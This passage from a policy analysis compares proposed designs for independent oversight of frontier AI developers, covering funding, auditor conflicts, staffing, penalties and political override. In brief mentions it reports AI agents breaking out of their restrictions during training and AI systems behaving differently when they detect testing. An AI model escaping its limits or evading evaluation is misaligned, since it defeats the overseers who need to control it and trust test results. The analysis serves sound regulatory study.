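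Thomas's design would not protect the governors' decisions. The supervising agency, whose head the president could dismiss at any time, would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals, veto new governors and punish the body for failing to enforce. Of the powers that let a ministry weaken an inspectorate, the design removes dismissal and limits control of the budget, but keeps the power to overturn decisions.

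Thomas can't drop the supervisor's powers, because American courts don't let a private body's rules take effect without government approval. The more independent the body became, the more easily a company could challenge its rules in court. He would instead restrict how the supervisor changes rules, by limiting the subjects it can address and requiring public comment, reasons and judicial review. Those limits would slow down a hostile supervisor and force it to leave a record, but a determined one could still push its changes through.

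The board is also less independent of the companies than it looks, even with a majority of outsiders, because a candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. Thomas wants outsiders whom the industry respects, but the rule also lets developers block anyone they expect to be strict. On a board like FINRA's, with 22 members, five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate by withholding their support. After several rounds of appointments, the independent seats might be filled with people developers are comfortable with, even if no single choice looked wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a similar "composition drift" on FINRA-style boards.

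Thomas's claim is therefore right about dismissal, partly right about money and wrong about individual decisions. His design also makes the regulator less dependent on the president by making it more dependent on the developers. This could be a good trade when a president wants to punish a company he dislikes, but it helps much less when the president and the developers want the same thing.

### Who pays the people who check

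Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI regulator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a little unfair to Thomas's plan, which would put a levy on companies that sell computing power, at a rate between a minimum and a maximum set by statute. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, and no developer could threaten to take its fee elsewhere, as a bond issuer could. But Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models, and other big sellers own stakes in developers, so the levy doesn't fully separate the regulator's money from the companies it regulates.

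Nguyen and colleagues want funders outside the industry to pay for defining "safe", and developers to pay for shared testing tools. This protects the definition, where a small change in wording could save a company the most, but leaves it dependent on governments or donors, who can lose interest.

Private auditors have a harder problem because they have few possible clients. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that in other fields an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least ten to stay within the 10 per cent limit and seven to stay within the 15 per cent limit. An auditor that served only five frontier developers would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit for AI or having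 auditors do more work outside the frontier companies.

Auditors depend even more on a client that also buys other services from them. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. ARI would send all verifiers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer, and make verifiers rotate. This is close to how the reformed audits in Gujarat worked. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one arrangement, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

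Developers now decide which evaluators may test their models, on what terms and for how long. Even a charity's evaluators, who take no fees, therefore have a reason to be lenient, because they need permission to test the next model. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting funding and access into the same multi-year agreements so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.

### What specialists cost

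Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. At that rate, 100 specialists would cost $100 million a year, ten times the American testing centre's whole allocation, excluding computing power. An industry levy could easily raise the money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A levy of 0.1 per cent on those deals alone would pay the 100 specialists for about five years.

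A regulator may not need to pay that much. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Even if the whole budget went to those staff, they would average less than £660,000 each, and their real pay must be far lower because the budget also covers computing and everything else the institute does. Some specialists will evidently accept less to do public work, at least for a few years. OpenAI wants the American centre to have the flexible hiring rules that Congress gave the government's semiconductor programme, along with temporary postings for experienced researchers. ARI suggests borrowing a national laboratory's pay and hiring powers.

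Higher salaries cannot quickly create more experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Licensing several competing verifiers would divide this small group among them, which counts against Ball's design in its first years. Many other qualified people have worked for developers and still own shares in them, which can be hard to sell if the company is private.

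Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. Ball suggests limiting the proportion of a verifier's staff who come from the industry. Thomas would borrow developers' employees for the committees that draft rules. Borrowing them keeps the rules up to date, but also lets people write standards for their own employers.

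### Access to models and power over them

An insulated regulator that sees only what companies choose to show it could repeat the failure at Hamaoka, where nuclear reviewers accepted false earthquake data for years. As of January 2026, outside evaluators usually had a few weeks or days with a new model before release. Most could only send it questions and read the answers. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's training data or internal workings. Some developers changed the model during the evaluation, which made the earlier results useless.

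Testing just before release can also be too late. OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions during internal training and evaluation in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but OpenAI understood its significance only after an audit in July. Thomas's and ARI's plans cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's plan requires a test before public release, but it also includes periodic outside assessments that would look at internal use.

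A regulator also needs penalties it is willing to use. Thomas's industry body would order extra testing or closer monitoring, and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that small steps work in banking because everyone knows the supervisor can take bigger ones. They also cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Suspending one of five frontier developers would be at least as big a political event as closing a major bank, so a regulator with only drastic penalties may impose none.

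### A release that failed its security test

Suppose a new model fails a required test because users can easily get around its safeguards and make it attack computer networks. Its developer wants to release it anyway, because a rival is about to launch. The president and the commerce secretary also want it released, to keep America ahead. The table shows what would probably happen under each design if everyone followed its rules.

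| Design | Who decides | How the government could get its way | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing centre (OpenAI) | The developer | It need not do anything | The test findings and the developer's response |
| Government examiners (ARI) | The regulator, with the release on hold during a dispute | Press or replace the regulator's head | The developer's safety framework and, on release, its test results |
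| New agency | The agency's board | The president replaces the board | Any dismissals, and whatever the statute makes the agency publish |
| Industry body (Thomas) | The body's staff, then its board | The supervisor reverses the decision or changes the rule | The reasons for a rule change, but perhaps little about a single appeal |
| Private verifiers (Ball) | The developer, which may lose its certificate | It need not do anything | Perhaps only that the developer lost its certificate |

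None of these designs would reliably keep the model off the market if the president was determined to see it released. They differ in how hard it would be for him to intervene and how visible his intervention would be. OpenAI's plan would be the easiest for him, because the developer alone decides whether to release the model. It does better on visibility, unless the centre misses its deadline, when there might be no findings to publish.

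In Thomas's design, the supervisor could get the model released either by changing the rule, which requires reasons and can end up in court, or by reversing the board's decision on appeal. The appeal could be much quieter, so a government that wanted to avoid attention would choose it. Thomas says that a federal court could hear a further appeal, but doesn't say whether the industry body could bring one. If only a losing developer can sue, nobody can challenge a decision in the developer's favour. Congress could fix this by letting the industry body sue its supervisor.

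Under Thomas's design, the supervisor would still have to overrule a formal finding from a board that the industry helped elect, and rivals that had paid to pass the same test would complain. The design is therefore a stronger obstacle than OpenAI's, and perhaps stronger than a new agency whose board the president can replace.

ARI's plan uses a different safeguard: it lets states keep stricter laws and gives developers no immunity from lawsuits. A state attorney general could go to court even if the federal regulator gave in. Under Ball's plan, a developer that lost its certificate could look for another verifier or release the model uncertified. Someone harmed by the model could then sue and obtain the test results as evidence, but only after the harm occurred.

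Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule that would improve all four designs. The regulator would publish the name and reasons of anyone who overrides a decision to stop a model, and would record its own decisions not to act. The researchers would start by asking developers to publish who can stop a model and who can override that person. Contracts with an outside supervisor would come next, and then a law, because a company can withdraw from a contract. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a professional interest in the idea. Still, a similar record would have made it harder to hide an override in any of the ministries described earlier.

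The government could still claim that publishing anything would help attackers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting three levels of disclosure in advance: ratings for the public, detailed findings for the developer, and classified information about dangerous abilities. In the example, the public could then learn that the model had failed and that the commerce secretary had overruled the testers, without learning how to get round the safeguards.

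### What carries over from other industries

Evidence from factories, mines and reactors supports some parts of these designs better than others. The lesson about who pays the auditor should apply well to AI, because an AI auditor with five possible clients needs each of them even more than the auditors in Gujarat needed the plants. Having a second team check a random sample of results should help too.

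Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a regulator can put a permanent team in every company, whereas a factory inspectorate must choose which of thousands of plants to visit. But the team depends on a handful of firms for information and future jobs, and will find it hard to treat any of them as routine. It will also be difficult to tell whether a reform worked, because five developers under one regulator leave almost nothing to compare, whereas researchers in China compared hundreds of counties.

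Standards for AI will also need frequent revision. A limit on chimney dust can stay useful for decades, but a new model may make a safety test obsolete within months. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most, in this case the developers. Insulating the people who apply the standards is therefore not enough, since much of the pressure will fall on those who revise them. Frequent revision also weakens the usual democratic defence of independent regulators, that they only apply standards elected politicians have chosen.

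An unreleased model exists only on computers that the developer controls, so regulators can't examine it from outside the way inspectors can measure a factory's smoke. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. An AI system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, no regulator can recall every copy.

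National security gives the government mixed motives. It wants to stop dangerous models, but also to use the most capable ones and keep them ahead of China's. The regulator would be a prime target for spies because its files would describe weaknesses in every leading model. Some secrecy is therefore reasonable, but it also makes political interference harder to see. Nuclear regulators also keep secrets, but the government rarely wants to use the power stations they oversee against a rival.

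The most worrying difference from many industrial standards is that AI safety duties impose mainly running costs. Developers have to test each new model, watch for misuse, filter its answers and pay security staff. As with a scrubber, and unlike a blast wall, the expense continues after installation, so a developer can save money at any time by doing less.

Suppose monitoring costs a developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), and skipping it for a year can bring a penalty of $365 million, the most the FRONTIER Act would allow for one violation lasting that long. On cost alone, the developer keeps monitoring only while the yearly chance of that penalty is above about 14 per cent. If a new administration cuts the regulator's staff and the chance drops to 5 per cent, the developer can save money by stopping, however strict the regulator was in its first years. Fear of lawsuits or of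 losing customers might still keep the developer monitoring.

AI developers might respond to weaker enforcement even faster than landowners in Brazil did, because switching off a filter takes less work than clearing land and satellites can't detect it. A yearly audit like Ball's could leave a developer unchecked for months. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with automatic monitoring, and suspend or downgrade a certificate when the system changes significantly.

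Steady funding matters more for such duties than an impressive launch. Thomas's levy, with a minimum rate fixed in law, is the best protection for funding in any of these plans, although Congress could still repeal it. ARI's whole system, including the regulator, would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The renewal review could remove outdated rules, but if Congress missed the deadline, developers could immediately stop paying for the required tests.
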